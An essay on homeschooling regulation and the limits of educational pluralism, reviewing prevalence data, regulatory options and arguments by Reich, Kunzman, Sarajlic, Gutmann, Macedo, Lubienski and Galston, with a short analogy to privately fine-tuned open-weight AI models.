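# Homeschooling regulation and the limits of educational pluralism, with private AI models as a parallel case

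## What homeschooling is and why it is the extreme case of educational choice

Homeschooling, which the British call home education, is education that parents direct at home instead of enrolling their child in a school. It is legal in every American state and in England, under requirements that range from none to regular proof of progress. Germany does not allow it. Courts and legislatures decide how much a state may require of homeschooling families. Political philosophers also continue to debate the question, because no other form of education gives one household so much control over what a child learns.

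Teaching children at home is ancient. In *Homeschooling in the United States*, Gaither distinguishes this practice from the modern movement, which arose in reaction to compulsory schooling and took political shape in the late 1970s. Its first American leaders had little in common. John Holt, an educator on the left, cared about children's rights; Raymond and Dorothy Moore, both Seventh-day Adventists, wanted children at home until at least age eight; and the theologian Rousas Rushdoony held that the state had no authority over a child's upbringing. The World Religions and Spirituality Project, an academic reference site, traces the movement from these three sources to its main lobby, the Home School Legal Defense Association, which two lawyers founded in 1983.

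### Who counts, and how many there are

Official definitions of homeschooling depend on enrollment. Under the definition on *Homeschooling*, a page from the National Center for Education Statistics, the American federal agency for school data, children are homeschooled if their parents report that they learn at home instead of at a public or private school, any part-time enrollment is no more than 24 hours a week, and temporary illness is not the only reason. A child can therefore spend three days a week in a classroom and still count. The English definition covers children whose parents choose to teach them at home instead of sending them to school full-time. It excludes children tutored by a local authority because they are too ill for school, and children who are not getting a suitable education anywhere.

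*Contemporary Homeschooling, Persistent Debates, and the Need for a New Generation* (Hamlin, 2024) cites research in which fewer than a quarter of American homeschooled children learn exclusively at home from their parents. The others combine home lessons with private tutors, cooperative classes, online courses or part-time school. In all these families, the parents choose the arrangement.

No one knows how many homeschooled children the United States has. The best federal figure is for 2022–23, when NCES surveyed a national sample of addresses and parents answered for 19,562 students. It found that 3.4 percent of children aged 5 to 17 were homeschooled. NCES's *A Higher Percentage of K–12 Students are Receiving Academic Instruction at Home* (2024) gives 5.2 percent when full-time virtual students of ordinary schools are included. Education Next's *What State Policymakers Should Know About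 Homeschoolers* converts the 3.4 percent to 1.76 million children. This is almost exactly the 2012 number, so in this series the pandemic surge only reversed a dip in the 2010s.

Other sources give higher numbers. Early in the pandemic, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey suggested that about 11 percent of students were homeschooled, but critics objected that many parents had counted remote schooling as homeschooling. After the Bureau revised its questions, the share was near 6 percent (CSG Midwest, *Homeschooling is on the rise, bringing more attention to state oversight*, 2025). Angela Watson of Johns Hopkins University compiles state registration counts. Her *Homeschool Participation* (2024) found a small, brief decline after the pandemic and then increases in most states with data. Her later figure for 2024–25, reported by Tuccille (2025) in the libertarian magazine Reason, is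 average growth of 5.4 percent, compared with about 2 percent a year before the pandemic.

The largest current estimate, 3.4 million for 2024–25, comes from Ray, Hoelzle and Pietersma (2026) of the National Home Education Research Institute. It deserves some care, since Brian Ray has long produced studies for the Home School Legal Defense Association. Registration data from 23 states gave a weighted average of 4.18 percent of school-age children, and the Census survey gave 6.53 percent. Ray and colleagues assumed that the state data run 20 percent too low and the survey 15 percent too low, raised both accordingly, averaged the results to 6.26 percent, and multiplied by 54.4 million children. Without these corrections the same procedure yields about 2.9 million, so roughly half a million of the children in the estimate depend on assumptions that Ray and colleagues say future research should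 test. They also concede that some parents in public school-at-home programs call themselves homeschoolers in the Census survey, which would make the survey figure too high rather than too low.

Better data would need a national register, and there is none. Nearly a quarter of the states do not require parents to tell the school district that they are homeschooling, according to the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Many of the states that do require it keep patchy records, Gaither found. The federal survey samples include few homeschoolers, and only 290 responded in 2007. In February 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting office cancelled the survey contract, and the next month the administration dismissed nearly all the NCES staff. According to The Hechinger Report, the full 2023 data are unlikely ever to appear. The American total is therefore best given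 as a range, from about 1.8 million to something above 3 million, with the lower figure two years older than the upper.

England instead relies on local authorities, which report the home-educated children they know of on a set day each term. Reporting has been mandatory since autumn 2024. The Department for Education's *Elective home education* gives 126,000 children for autumn 2025, or 1.5 percent of the age group, up from 111,700 a year earlier, though some of the rise may come from better record-keeping. Over 2024/25, authorities recorded 175,900 children who were home-educated at some point; 78,000 started that year, and 28,100 went back to school. These counts involve no sampling, but they miss children whose families the authorities do not know about. Most English parents have had no duty to tell the authorities that they are home-educating, and local authorities told the government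 that they believe their own totals are too low.

### From one common school to a single family

A liberal state guarantees equal basic freedoms and does not impose one view of the good life on its citizens. Schooling makes this difficult because children must learn something, and whoever chooses the lessons also chooses some values. One response is educational pluralism, the view that the state should allow, and perhaps fund, schools with different moral and religious outlooks so that no single outlook becomes official. Ordering the possible arrangements from most to least public control makes it easier to see how far this permission can extend.

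The common school, a single public school that all the children of a district attend, is at one end of the range. The state hires and trains the teachers, sets the lessons, and decides which children sit together. Compulsory attendance laws required parents to share their authority over a child with publicly certified teachers for part of the day, a point Curren and Blokhuis emphasize in *The Prima Facie Case against Homeschooling*. This arrangement gives the public an adult outside the family who sees the child every weekday and answers to someone other than the parents.

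The next step is public funding for schools with different outlooks. England uses taxes to fund Anglican, Catholic, Jewish and Muslim schools. The state no longer insists on a single outlook, but because it funds the schools, it can set conditions on teachers' qualifications, subjects, admissions and tests. A private school that takes no public money escapes the conditions attached to it, often including the rule that teachers hold a state certificate. Officials can still register and inspect the school because it is an institution with an address, and its pupils still spend their days with other people's children and with adults who are not their relatives.

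A homeschooling family need not have any of this. The teacher is usually a parent without training, the child has classmates only if the parents arrange them, and there are no school premises to inspect. In a state without registration, officials may not even know that the child is being homeschooled, let alone whether anyone is teaching them. This last loss differs in kind from the earlier ones, because a government that may not dictate a school's lessons can still notice when the school collapses, but without a list of homeschooled children it does not know which families to check.

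Most American children are near the public end of this range. In the Census survey of August and September 2024, as Ray and colleagues report it, about 83 percent attended public schools, 10.5 percent attended private schools, and 6.5 percent learned at home. The four categories also overlap, since a child may take algebra at the local high school and history at home. Some states now give homeschooling parents public money to spend on a child's learning through education savings accounts. Legislatures can attach conditions to this money, so a family that accepts it may regain a publicly funded education but lose some of its independence.

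### What a state can require

A government that wants to regain some control has several instruments, ranging from weak to strong, and an argument that justifies a weak one may not justify a strong one.

Nearly a quarter of American states have the weakest form of regulation, which puts no duty at all on homeschooling parents. Under registration, parents only have to tell the authorities that a child is learning at home, and the teaching is not judged. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 provides for compulsory registers in every local authority in England and Wales. The Department for Education's *Children Not in School* (2026) gives the government's reason, which is that authorities already have a duty to find children without a suitable education and cannot perform it for children they have never heard of. A state that requires certain subjects goes further, because it regulates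 the content of the teaching. New York lists what a homeschooled child must study in each grade. Subject requirements are nearly as old as the homeschooling movement. In 1978 a Massachusetts court accepted homeschooling on condition that the parents were competent, taught the required subjects and let someone verify the child's progress.

Assessment checks results through a test, a portfolio of work or an outside evaluation. Poland examines its roughly 54,800 home-educated pupils, and from September 2027 they must sit those exams in person at a school before a commission, according to Infor.pl's *Mniej chętnych na edukację domową* (2026). Such rules can be weaker in practice than in law. West Virginia also requires assessments, but its officials put compliance at about 60 percent.

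Under curriculum review, an official examines the parents' teaching plan. New Jersey's Assembly Bill 5825 proposed a version of this that would have required parents to align their lessons with the state's learning standards, keep a portfolio and submit to an outside evaluation. Opponents, including a contributor to Education Next, see such rules as a burden that would interfere with families' reasons for leaving school. Curriculum review gives the state considerably more control than a list of required subjects, because a parent can meet a requirement to teach history with almost any history book, whereas a reviewer can reject the book.

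Prior approval requires a family to get permission before it begins homeschooling. England's new law requires this only for a limited group, chiefly children with a recent child-protection history and pupils whom a council has placed in special schools. A presumptive ban forbids homeschooling unless the parents show a reason for an exception. Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor, is its best-known American advocate. In Harvard Magazine's *What rights do children have in homeschooling?* (2020), she grants that some parents teach as well as any public school but would require each family to prove its case before opting out. No American state has adopted a presumptive ban. Sweden comes close, since its school law allows home education only in exceptional circumstances. The last instrument is the outright ban, and Germany is the standard example.

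### Three claims and a test case

Disputes over these instruments are about the claims of three parties on a child's education. Parents want to pass on a way of life, and they usually know the child best. The public needs citizens who can support themselves and take part in governing. Children have to live with the result, so they have interests of their own, including learning basic skills and, on some accounts, being able to question their household's beliefs. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, called this last ability "minimalist autonomy" and built much of his argument on it. He also warned against any theory that recognizes only one claimant, because it would permit despotism by parents, the state or children.

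The claims of the parents, the public and the child are present in every kind of schooling, but outside homeschooling someone other than the parents represents at least one of them. A certified teacher acts for the public and, with luck, for the child. Homeschooling is the extreme case because the parents act for all three, and if they misjudge the child's interest, no one else is there to disagree. This explains why Reich put it at the center of his discussion in *Bridging Liberalism and Multiculturalism in America* (2002).

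Before Reich, theorists had worked mainly from two lawsuits. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Amish parents refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), Christian parents in Tennessee objected to certain classroom readings. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a case focused directly on homeschooling, as Robert Kunzman notes in *Education, Schooling, and Children's Rights*, so scholars who started from case law had no closer cases to use. Reich thought the two lawsuits had drawn far more attention than they deserved. Glanzer's critical response, *Rethinking the Boundaries and Burdens of Parental Authority over Education* (2008), gives Reich's reasons with page references.

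One reason is scale. A cautious estimate from around 2000 put the number of homeschooled children at 1.3 million, nearly twice the 737,000 in conservative Christian schools, and most homeschooled children faced minimal or unenforced rules. A theory built on the Amish, by contrast, concerns a tiny and unusual community. The other reason is how much parents control. The *Yoder* parents had already sent their children to school for eight grades, and the *Mozert* parents left theirs in public school for every lesson except the offending ones. A judge could side with either family and leave most of the child's schooling in public view. Homeschooling parents can control the whole educational environment from the first year to the last, so nobody can put off the question of where their authority stops by pointing to what else a school provides. Glanzer, who rejects most of Reich's recommendations,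 agrees with him on this point.

The argument from control has weakened somewhat since 2002. If fewer than a quarter of homeschooled children learn only from their parents, then only a minority now experience the total control that Reich described, and often only for a time. Education Next cites a survey in which 17 percent of adults who had ever been homeschooled were homeschooled for their entire schooling. Yet parents still choose the tutor or cooperative, and they can withdraw the child at any time. Perhaps few families use this power to shut out every other influence, but in a state without registration or assessment, officials cannot tell which ones do.

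Reich argued for regulating homeschooling rather than banning it. Parents would have to register with the local authorities, show that their arrangements meet educational standards, and use a curriculum that exposes the child to values other than their own. Children would take standardized tests every year, and those who repeatedly fell behind would have to attend school. Reich also hoped that families would drift back to public schools. How much of this follows from his philosophy is open to question, and in his reply to Glanzer he granted that nobody can derive a complete policy from arguments about principle.

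AI models now come in a similar range. A widely used model with one set of values, chosen by its developer, resembles a common school because everyone meets the same outlook and critics know where to complain. A personalized model adapts its answers to one user through instructions, stored memory or further training. The user makes some of the choices, but the company that hosts the model still sets conditions of service, much as a government sets conditions on a school it pays for. A private copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, is the counterpart of the homeschool. Its owner can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples until its behavior changes, and can do so on a private computer without any authority knowing that the copy exists. One person then chooses both the lessons and the values. The public has an interest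 in how such a model behaves, as it does in how children grow up. But a homeschooled child also has a claim, and it is much less clear who, if anyone, has the equivalent claim in the case of a model.

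## The child's interest in autonomy and basic skills

A homeschooled child has a claim on her education that is separate from what her parents and the public want from it. Nearly everyone who writes about homeschooling agrees that she should learn to read, write and calculate. They disagree about whether she is also owed the ability to question her parents' beliefs and, if so, what officials could do about it. Reich's 2002 book argued that she is owed this ability, and later writers have mostly developed their positions in response to him. Glanzer laid out Reich's argument step by step before criticizing it, and Reich accepted Glanzer's summary as helpful and fair in *On Regulating Homeschooling*.

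### Three interests in one child

Reich accepts that parents want to pass on a way of life and usually know the child best, but he doubts that the child's welfare justifies giving them the final say. People disagree about what is in a child's "best interests" because they disagree about what makes a good life. Nobody disputes that children need food, shelter and affection, but a parent's duty to meet those needs doesn't settle who should choose a child's lessons. Reich concludes that if the law keeps the best-interests standard, the state and the child must have some part in defining it.

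The state's interest in citizens who can function independently begins with what Reich calls baseline competencies, meaning enough reading and arithmetic to follow a street sign or fill out a job application. The child needs these for her own sake, and almost all parents want them for her. Reich also counts minimalist autonomy as part of independent functioning. The child needs this too, but a parent may not want it for her. Because of this possible conflict, Reich treats the child's interests separately. He points out that traditional legal analysis considers only the interests of parents and the state, and he wanted courts to hear from the child herself where appropriate.

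### What minimalist autonomy requires

Reich defines minimalist autonomy as the ability to "reflect independently and critically" on one's basic commitments, values, desires and beliefs, whether or not one chose them, together with a range of meaningful ways of life to choose from and act on. The standard is minimal because it requires only that a person be able to step back from the values she has, whereas accounts that descend from Kant require her to be something like their author. A devout Catholic or someone who lives by a strict tradition can meet Reich's standard, provided that nobody compelled the decision and that she could reconsider if that way of life no longer seemed worthwhile. A person who follows her parents' religious exhortations without ever thinking about them does not meet it.

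The requirement of real alternatives matters because reflection alone may change little. A young woman might see that she does not want the life her parents prepared her for and still have no other, if she has no usable skills and knows nobody outside her community. Reich also thinks that hearing about other ways of life is not enough, and he wants "sustained intellectual engagement" with values that differ from those at home. In *The Civic Perils of Homeschooling* (2002), an ASCD magazine article for educators, he wrote that students should meet materials, ideas and people that neither they nor their parents selected in advance. He did not claim that homeschooling usually fails to provide this, and he granted in the book that some homeschooling parents foster autonomy better than public schools do.

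Reich gives a political and a personal reason why children are owed autonomy. The political reason is that a liberal state depends on its citizens' consent, which means little from someone who could never have withheld it. The personal reason is that autonomy gives a person self-respect and protects her from servility. Reich borrows the term "ethically servile" from the philosopher Eamonn Callan, who applies it to people whose deference to others goes so deep that they cannot question it. The personal reason is weaker because someone who has never doubted her upbringing may have plenty of self-respect, while the political reason applies however she feels.

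Reich concludes from this that neither parents nor the state may give children an education that makes them servile, or resist one that promotes autonomy. Parents' authority over education ends when they use it in a way that keeps a child from becoming an adult who can function independently, or that "disables or retards" her minimalist autonomy. The state must then step in. He adds that a capacity has to exist before anyone can respect it, so the state may override autonomy now to build it for later. Glanzer later made the same argument on behalf of parents.

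### The four proposals

Besides registration and annual tests, Reich wanted parents to show that their arrangements meet educational standards, which puts the burden of proof on the family. He also wanted children exposed to values other than their parents' own. Parents could do this by submitting their curriculum for review, choosing materials from a state-approved list, or enrolling the child in some public school or community college classes that deal with cultural diversity.

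Only the exposure requirement depends entirely on autonomy. A reading test does not measure servility, and a register records where a child is learning regardless of what she believes. Reich argued in 2008 that even a reader who rejects everything he says about autonomy should accept registration and tests of basic skills, because without them nobody can find the children who are not learning to read. Opponents who defeat the exposure requirement would therefore still have to answer his case for registration and testing.

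Reich expected resistance from parents who deny that any secular authority may supervise a child's upbringing, and he thought the conflict might be "endemic and inevitable". The phrase comes from a 2001 version of his argument, which *The Liberal State Thesis* (King, 2005) quotes at length and rejects. King, a political scientist who homeschooled his two children, belongs to the group Reich had in mind. He holds that God entrusts children to their parents, so a child has no educational interest apart from theirs, and the state is the last resort when parents abuse or abandon their responsibility. This argument will persuade few people who do not share his theology.

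King's objection about age does not depend on his theology. Reich's definition of autonomy describes something adults do, and he names no age at which a child should be able to do it. King doubts that a seven-year-old has any autonomy to protect, and he thinks teaching her values contrary to her parents' will only confuse her. One can reply that the interest belongs to the adult she will become. That answers the objection about principle, but officials deciding whether a particular nine-year-old was being held back would still need a standard for that age.

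### Inherited beliefs and an authentic identity

Sarajlic (2019), in *Homeschooling and authenticity*, argues that homeschooling aims to reproduce the parents' beliefs and culture, and that a child educated with this aim is unlikely to develop an identity of her own. He uses this argument against parents on the left and the right, who often defend homeschooling by saying that schools press children into one mold while a home lets each child become who she is. If he is right, these parents may be applying a double standard, objecting to the school's mold only because it is not theirs, though he admits he cannot be certain that this is the best explanation.

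Sarajlic draws some of his evidence about parents' aims from homeschooling's defenders. Brian Ray has written that parents' main motive is to pass on particular cultural and ethnic values, and Kunzman found in his field research that conservative Christian parents mainly wanted to shape their children's minds through religious doctrine. Sarajlic also argues that pupils should learn to judge what a teacher tells them, so the teacher must be able to accept it when they disagree. He thinks parents care too much whether their child accepts their beliefs, and that the child feels this.

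It is hard to say when an identity is authentic, because every upbringing shapes the self that will later judge it. The philosopher Robert Noggle holds that a child's first self is authentic by default, because she has no other. On this view, any upbringing would be acceptable. Stefaan Cuypers instead holds that a childhood influence is authentic if the adult can bear moral responsibility for the conduct that comes from it. Sarajlic replies with the case of a man whose parents taught him that evolution is false. Society holds him responsible for the belief, in that no university will hire him to teach biology, so his parents' teaching would pass Cuypers's test.

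For Sarajlic, an identity is authentic when it is accurate, just as the label "Rembrandt" is authentic when Rembrandt painted the picture. A person needs good reasons to identify as she does, which requires the means to understand the world and her place in it. Sarajlic adapts an idea from David Chalmers, who argues that all truths can be worked out from a compact set of basic ones, called a scrutability base. In a school curriculum this would include logic, basic mathematics, an understanding of one's own experience and perspective, the laws of physics, and the main findings of natural science, such as the age of the universe and evolution. Sarajlic holds that if a child learns these without coercion or manipulation, the commitments she later adopts will be her own.

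Like Curren and Blokhuis in *The Prima Facie Case against Homeschooling*, he considers homeschooling unjustified unless someone shows otherwise, but he would not ban it. Parents would have to show that they cover the base, and a government agency would validate their approach. He opposes having officials vet every book because the task would be enormous and could harm the relationship between parent and child.

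Sarajlic's argument is weakest where it extends from conservative Christians to all homeschoolers. He justifies this by saying that conservative Christians are the majority of homeschoolers and dominate the movement's politics, but political influence is little evidence of how a secular family teaches. He also cites research on Black parents who homeschool to protect their children from racism in schools, which is a different aim from passing on a doctrine. Even parents who want to pass on their beliefs can fail. There is a tension in his remedy as well. If a parent's emotional hold prevents a child from judging her lessons, a chapter on evolution will not loosen it, and if covering the base is enough, that hold matters less than he says.

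### Schooling and education

Kunzman begins *Education, Schooling, and Children's Rights* (2012) with two imaginary twelve-year-olds. Rebecca comes home from school, practices the piano, helps her father compare prices at the grocery store and talks politics at dinner. Jeff does much the same, but he is homeschooled, so his mother records the day as fine arts, mathematics and social studies. Kunzman calls this broader learning "Life as Education" and contrasts it with formal schooling. American law lets the state regulate schooling but leaves child-rearing to parents unless there is evidence of abuse or neglect. In Jeff's home, schooling and child-rearing are the same activity, so a state that regulated all of his schooling would also be regulating his family's dinner conversations.

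Kunzman therefore asks which of a child's interests the state should enforce as legal rights. People must be reasonably clear about what the interest is and when it has been met, and the state must be able to secure it. Almost everyone would call growing up in a loving family a moral right, but it meets neither condition, and no statute could define how much love is enough. Basic literacy and numeracy do qualify. Because children in a homeschooling family learn everywhere, Kunzman would have the state ignore the parents' lesson records and test what the child can do.

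In his view, autonomy meets neither condition. Liberal philosophers disagree about what it is. Some stress choosing one's own course from many options, and others stress reflecting on one's beliefs. Anders Schinkel objects that such standards exclude the average person and proposes something closer to self-control. Most of the conservative Christian parents in Kunzman's research also said they wanted their children to think for themselves, though few of these philosophers would recommend their methods. There is also no reliable way to measure autonomy in millions of children.

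A custody case shows what could happen if judges tried. In 2011 the New Hampshire Supreme Court upheld an order sending ten-year-old Amanda Kurowski, whose mother had homeschooled her, to public school. A court was involved only because her parents shared decisions about her and disagreed about homeschooling. The lower court relied partly on a counselor's observation that the girl seemed to reflect "her mother's rigidity on questions of faith". Kunzman asks how many ten-year-olds have a nuanced view of their religion, and whether the court would have worried about a child equally rigid about the environment.

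He still calls autonomy a moral right that grows more important as children get older, and he thinks the public should promote it by persuasion. He also suspects that most homeschooled children are no less autonomous than public school students, because children in the families he observed argued back. He adds that even adults who now denounce their homeschooling show by doing so that they learned to think independently. That inference is unreliable because the critics would not include people whose upbringing left them unable to question it, and so cannot show how common such people are.

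### Can a required curriculum produce autonomy?

Reich never wanted officials to judge a child's autonomy, so Kunzman's objection to such judgments does not defeat Reich's proposal. He had already called measuring autonomy in children a "probably quixotic quest". Officials would check the curriculum instead, which is much easier to inspect. Glanzer objects that this makes matters worse, since the state would be imposing a method for reaching a goal that it cannot observe. He compares it to a government that cannot agree on what "moral" means but requires every child to study the Ten Commandments anyway.

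Glanzer also thinks there are other ways to develop autonomy. Some parents believe that a child must belong to a tradition, with its language and stories, before she can examine it or any other, just as nobody is free to play Mozart without years of practice. Such parents restrict her autonomy early so that she can exercise it later. Reich would allow the state to do the same. Glanzer cites the fiction of Chaim Potok, whose young characters learn to think critically almost entirely within Judaism, through arguments among Hasidic Jews and atheist scholars. He doubts that a required textbook or a community college course could match this, because a student can read about a way of life without ever considering whether to live it.

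Reich replied that his curriculum might not reliably foster autonomy, but that no policy in any field guarantees its result, including rules for public schools. He had always described his regulations as "tentative and provisional", and he invited Glanzer to propose others that would honor the child's interest.

This is a good answer to the demand for a guarantee. A speed limit is worth having even though it does not guarantee safe driving. But a government can count accidents before and after it changes a speed limit, and Reich has no comparable measure of autonomy. If autonomy cannot be measured, nobody can tell whether the required curriculum helps a little, does nothing, or makes a child cling harder to what she already believes. Glanzer's alternative has the same defect. He offers no evidence that initiation into a tradition leads to independent judgment later, and he does not say by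 when it should. Reich can still claim that contact with other views is a condition of autonomy, even if it does not produce it, because a child cannot weigh a way of life she has never encountered.

### A child who passes every test

In a hypothetical case, Hannah's parents teach her at home from the age of five until she is eighteen. She reads well, passes every annual test and could hold a job. Her tutors and friends share her parents' outlook, the books in the house reflect it, and she has never met anyone who rejects it or come across an argument against it. Nobody has threatened or deceived her. At eighteen she is content and plans to live as her parents do.

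King would leave this family alone, and might think the parents had done well. Glanzer would also leave them alone, because he thinks officials should act only on evidence that a child is failing in basic skills. He would not even require the annual tests unless Hannah took part in publicly funded classes or activities. He might still admit that her upbringing was narrower than the one in Potok's novels, which at least contain disagreement. Kunzman would test her, find she can read and calculate, and stop there. He could say that her parents had failed in a moral duty and that others should try to persuade them of it, but he would add that few homeschooled children are so cut off.

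Sarajlic would have the agency approve the girl's parents if they taught her logic, physics and evolution, because those subjects cover the base. It should approve them even though she has never heard a rival view of how to live. Reich thinks contact with such views is essential, but Sarajlic does not include it in the base. If her parents left out evolution, Sarajlic would have the agency refuse approval, though he does not say what should happen next.

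Only Reich would count the missing views themselves as a failure that the law should correct. But the sanction he specifies, compulsory school attendance, follows repeated academic failure, and Hannah has none. Officials would have to act earlier, by rejecting her parents' arrangements until they included something from outside. The parents might then choose a book from the approved list. Her mother could read it with her and refute it page by page, which would satisfy the law but change little for Hannah. A community college class would be harder to counteract because it would put her in a room with people her parents did not choose, and it is also the option closest to sending her to school.

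## The public's interest in citizenship and shared civic learning

The imaginary Hannah, who passes every test and has never met anyone who disagrees with her parents, will be able to vote when she turns eighteen, and she may sit on a jury. Other people will live under laws that she helps to choose, so they have a reason to care about her education even if she is happy with it. Theorists discuss this interest as part of civic education, the teaching of the knowledge, skills and attitudes that citizens of a democracy need. Reich says little to defend the idea that the state has such an interest because he thinks almost everyone accepts it. Theorists disagree about whether children have to learn any of this in common, and whether a family that teaches alone can supply it.

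### Deliberating as equals

The political theorist Amy Gutmann argues for common civic learning in *Democratic Education* (1987). Because citizens disagree about what children should learn, she holds that they should decide together by democratic means, rather than leave the decision wholly to the state or wholly to parents. The next generation must be able to reopen that decision, which limits what anyone may do to children in the meantime. Under her principle of nonrepression, neither the state nor any group within it may use education to stifle rational discussion of rival views of the good life and the good society. Under her principle of nondiscrimination, every educable child must get an education good enough for taking part in politics.

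Nonrepression applies to parents as well as governments. On this account, a mother who keeps every rival view from her daughter denies the girl a share in decisions that the mother expects to take part in herself. A child could memorize the branches of government and still be unprepared to deliberate as an equal, which means hearing an objection from someone who believes it and answering with reasons that person might accept. A parent can present the opposing case, but the child knows it is an exercise. Curren and Blokhuis, quoted in Dill and Elliot's *The Private Voice* (2019), conclude that children need a common school, where they learn a shared language of civil discourse among diverse peers who have the same standing as future citizens.

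Gutmann's argument supports practice in disagreement more directly than it supports school attendance. A school in a homogeneous district may offer little such practice, while a debate league or a cooperative of diverse families may offer more. A state could ask homeschooling parents to show that their child regularly argues with people outside the household, though officials would find it hard to tell real arguments from staged ones.

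Stephen Macedo, another political theorist, tried to ask less of religious families. His 1995 article on fundamentalist objections to civic education follows the philosopher John Rawls in separating two kinds of liberalism, as Van Norden (1995) explains in *Van Norden Reviews Macedo*. Comprehensive liberalism holds up autonomy or individuality as an ideal for the whole of life. Political liberalism, which Macedo prefers, offers only terms on which people with different ideals can share a state. It requires a child to accept that others have the same rights as she does, and that laws need reasons people of other faiths could share, but it doesn't require her to examine her own faith. Macedo still thinks the state must teach this deliberately, because a liberal order depends on citizens having certain habits that they may not acquire otherwise. He accepts that such teaching will make some religious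 ways of life harder to pass on.

Under Macedo's view, Hannah's parents could teach her that every other religion is false, as long as they also taught her to respect the rights of people who follow those religions. Officials could check whether her lessons covered religious liberty and equal citizenship, but checking whether she had accepted those principles would be as hard as measuring autonomy.

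Gutmann doubted that Macedo's version requires much less in practice. In *Civic Education and Social Diversity* (1995) she argued that the skills citizens need to judge political questions are mostly the same ones they need to judge how to live. A girl who learns to ask politicians for evidence may later ask her father for it too. If Gutmann is right, religious parents gain little from being told that the state cares only about politics. Macedo's version still helps them when the state decides what to enforce, because it gives the state no reason to act against a child who is devout and unquestioning at home but fair to others in public.

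### What leaves the school with the child

Christopher Lubienski's objection to homeschooling would apply even if every homeschooled child became a model citizen. *Whither the Common Good* (Lubienski, 2000) argues that education is partly a public good, because everyone benefits from living among educated people, and that homeschooling damages it for the children who remain in public schools. Families who leave take their social capital with them, meaning the time, contacts and effort they put into the school, and they stop pressing it to improve. Lubienski describes a dissatisfied parent's choice as one between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (staying and complaining), terms that the economist Albert Hirschman had made familiar. He thinks public schools are unusually open to complaint through local elections and school meetings. In his account, when the parents most willing to complain leave,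 the school gets worse and gives others a reason to follow, so homeschooling is both a reaction to declining schools and a cause of the decline.

The harm to public schools when families leave to homeschool depends on how many leave and which ones. If about one child in thirty is homeschooled, an average school loses few families, though losing two or three energetic ones could affect a small school. Parents who leave still pay school taxes and can vote in school board elections, and some keep a child in one or two classes. Their leaving can also give district officials a reason to ask why, since the district loses pupils and often the funding that follows them. The same concern applies to families who choose private schools or move to a richer suburb, and few people would forbid either.

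Lubienski's claim is also hard to turn into a rule. Registration, testing and curriculum review would not bring any parent's effort back to the public school. Only attendance would, so his argument supports either a ban or persuasion. A ban on these grounds would require a child to attend a school for the sake of the other pupils, even if she learned more at home. Persuasion is easier to defend, and it is close to Reich's hope that homeschooling families would drift back.

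### The Hawkins County readers

In *Mozert*, a federal court decided whether a public school could require students to read the same material. The parents' objection resembles the one many homeschoolers make, and some of the judges' reasoning depended on the parents being free to homeschool. *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, summarizes the facts and reprints parts of the three opinions.

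The school board in Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a series of Holt, Rinehart and Winston readers for grades one through eight. According to Casebriefs, a site that summarizes cases for law students, Vicki Frost read a story involving mental telepathy in her daughter's sixth-grade book and then found other themes that conflicted with her religion. The principal agreed to alternative reading for families who objected, but the board later voted unanimously to end such arrangements. The families sued, objecting to passages about evolution, magic, women with successful careers and a single world society.

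The families won at trial in October 1986, when Judge Thomas Hull ruled that the schools must let their children opt out of the reading program. According to Education Week (1986), some people praised the decision as a victory for religious freedom and others condemned it as a threat to public education. The families were also awarded $51,531. A critic of the ruling argued in Education Week that the state had an interest in exposing children to a wide variety of material that reflected a plural society, as well as in teaching them to read, and that a child who read a different book would miss that exposure.

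In August 1987 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit unanimously reversed Hull's decision, but its three judges gave different reasons. Chief Judge Lively held that the schools had exposed the children to ideas without compelling them to act against their faith, since nobody had made them affirm a belief or perform a ritual. He added that punishing a pupil for disputing the readings might have been unconstitutional. He also wrote that a public school may teach civil tolerance, which means living peacefully beside people of other religions, but not religious tolerance, which would mean accepting those religions as equally true.

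Judge Kennedy agreed, but she thought the schools would have won even if the reading textbooks did burden the families' religion. In her view, pupils have to discuss difficult moral questions to prepare for self-government, and no substitute would work because any textbook series that taught critical reading would raise the same objections. This is close to Gutmann's argument.

Judge Boggs thought the burden was real. Until the 1960s the Catholic Church listed books that its members could not read without mortal sin, and he saw no constitutional difference between a Catholic child made to read one of them and the children in Hawkins County. He also noted that nobody had testified to any problems while the alternative reading arrangement lasted. He voted with the others only because he found nothing in the Supreme Court's decisions that let him override a school board's choice of curriculum.

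Theorists are similarly divided. Macedo denies that the parents had a right to an exemption. He admits that the readers would affect some faiths more than others, but thinks any civic education would. Gutmann, writing with Dennis Thompson in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), also rejected the parents' claim. Defenders of the parents reply that a reader that presents many outlooks teaches an attitude as well as facts. They argue that a child who meets her religion as one of many learns to regard it as an option, while her parents believe it is true. Boggs seems right that this is a burden, at least for families whose faith forbids the reading itself. A state may still sometimes impose a burden for a good enough reason, but the schools had already tried the accommodation and had no evidence that it did any harm.

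The ruling gives little support to anyone who wants to require similar lessons of homeschoolers. Lively noted that Tennessee let dissatisfied parents use church or private schools or teach their children at home. Boggs also relied on the existence of a lawful alternative, though he recognized its cost. Tuition at the religious schools some of the children attended roughly doubled the average resident's state and local tax burden. A state that required homeschoolers to use a multicultural curriculum, as Reich proposes, would remove the alternative that made the Hawkins County requirement easier to accept.

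### Diversity before autonomy

William Galston, a political theorist who served in the Clinton White House, defends families like these without denying that the public has a stake in their children. In *Two Concepts of Liberalism* (1995), he distinguishes a liberalism that promotes autonomy from one that protects diversity. He describes autonomy as a commitment to "sustained rational examination of self, others, and social practices," as quoted in the abstract of *Two Concepts of Liberalism in Establishment Clause Jurisprudence*. Galston thinks a state that promotes autonomy takes sides against people who live by faith or tradition. He would rather return to an older purpose of liberal politics, letting people with deep religious differences live under one government.

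Galston still requires a civic minimum. The state may protect children's lives and the normal development of their basic abilities, and it may make sure that they learn enough to take part in society, the economy and politics. He also wants civic education to teach tolerance, which he thinks is compatible with complete certainty about one's own religion. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), he agrees with Macedo that citizens do not acquire liberal habits automatically and that the state cannot leave the job to civil society, but he denies that the need for civic education justifies any particular means of providing it. According to a review of his work in *The Christian Century*, he reasons that civic unity depends on unforced consent, that children are unlikely to become tolerant if the state forces tolerance on their parents, and that a state that makes room for dissenters may earn their gratitude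 and show them what tolerance looks like. Galston adds that the known conduct of fringe groups gives no cause for alarm.

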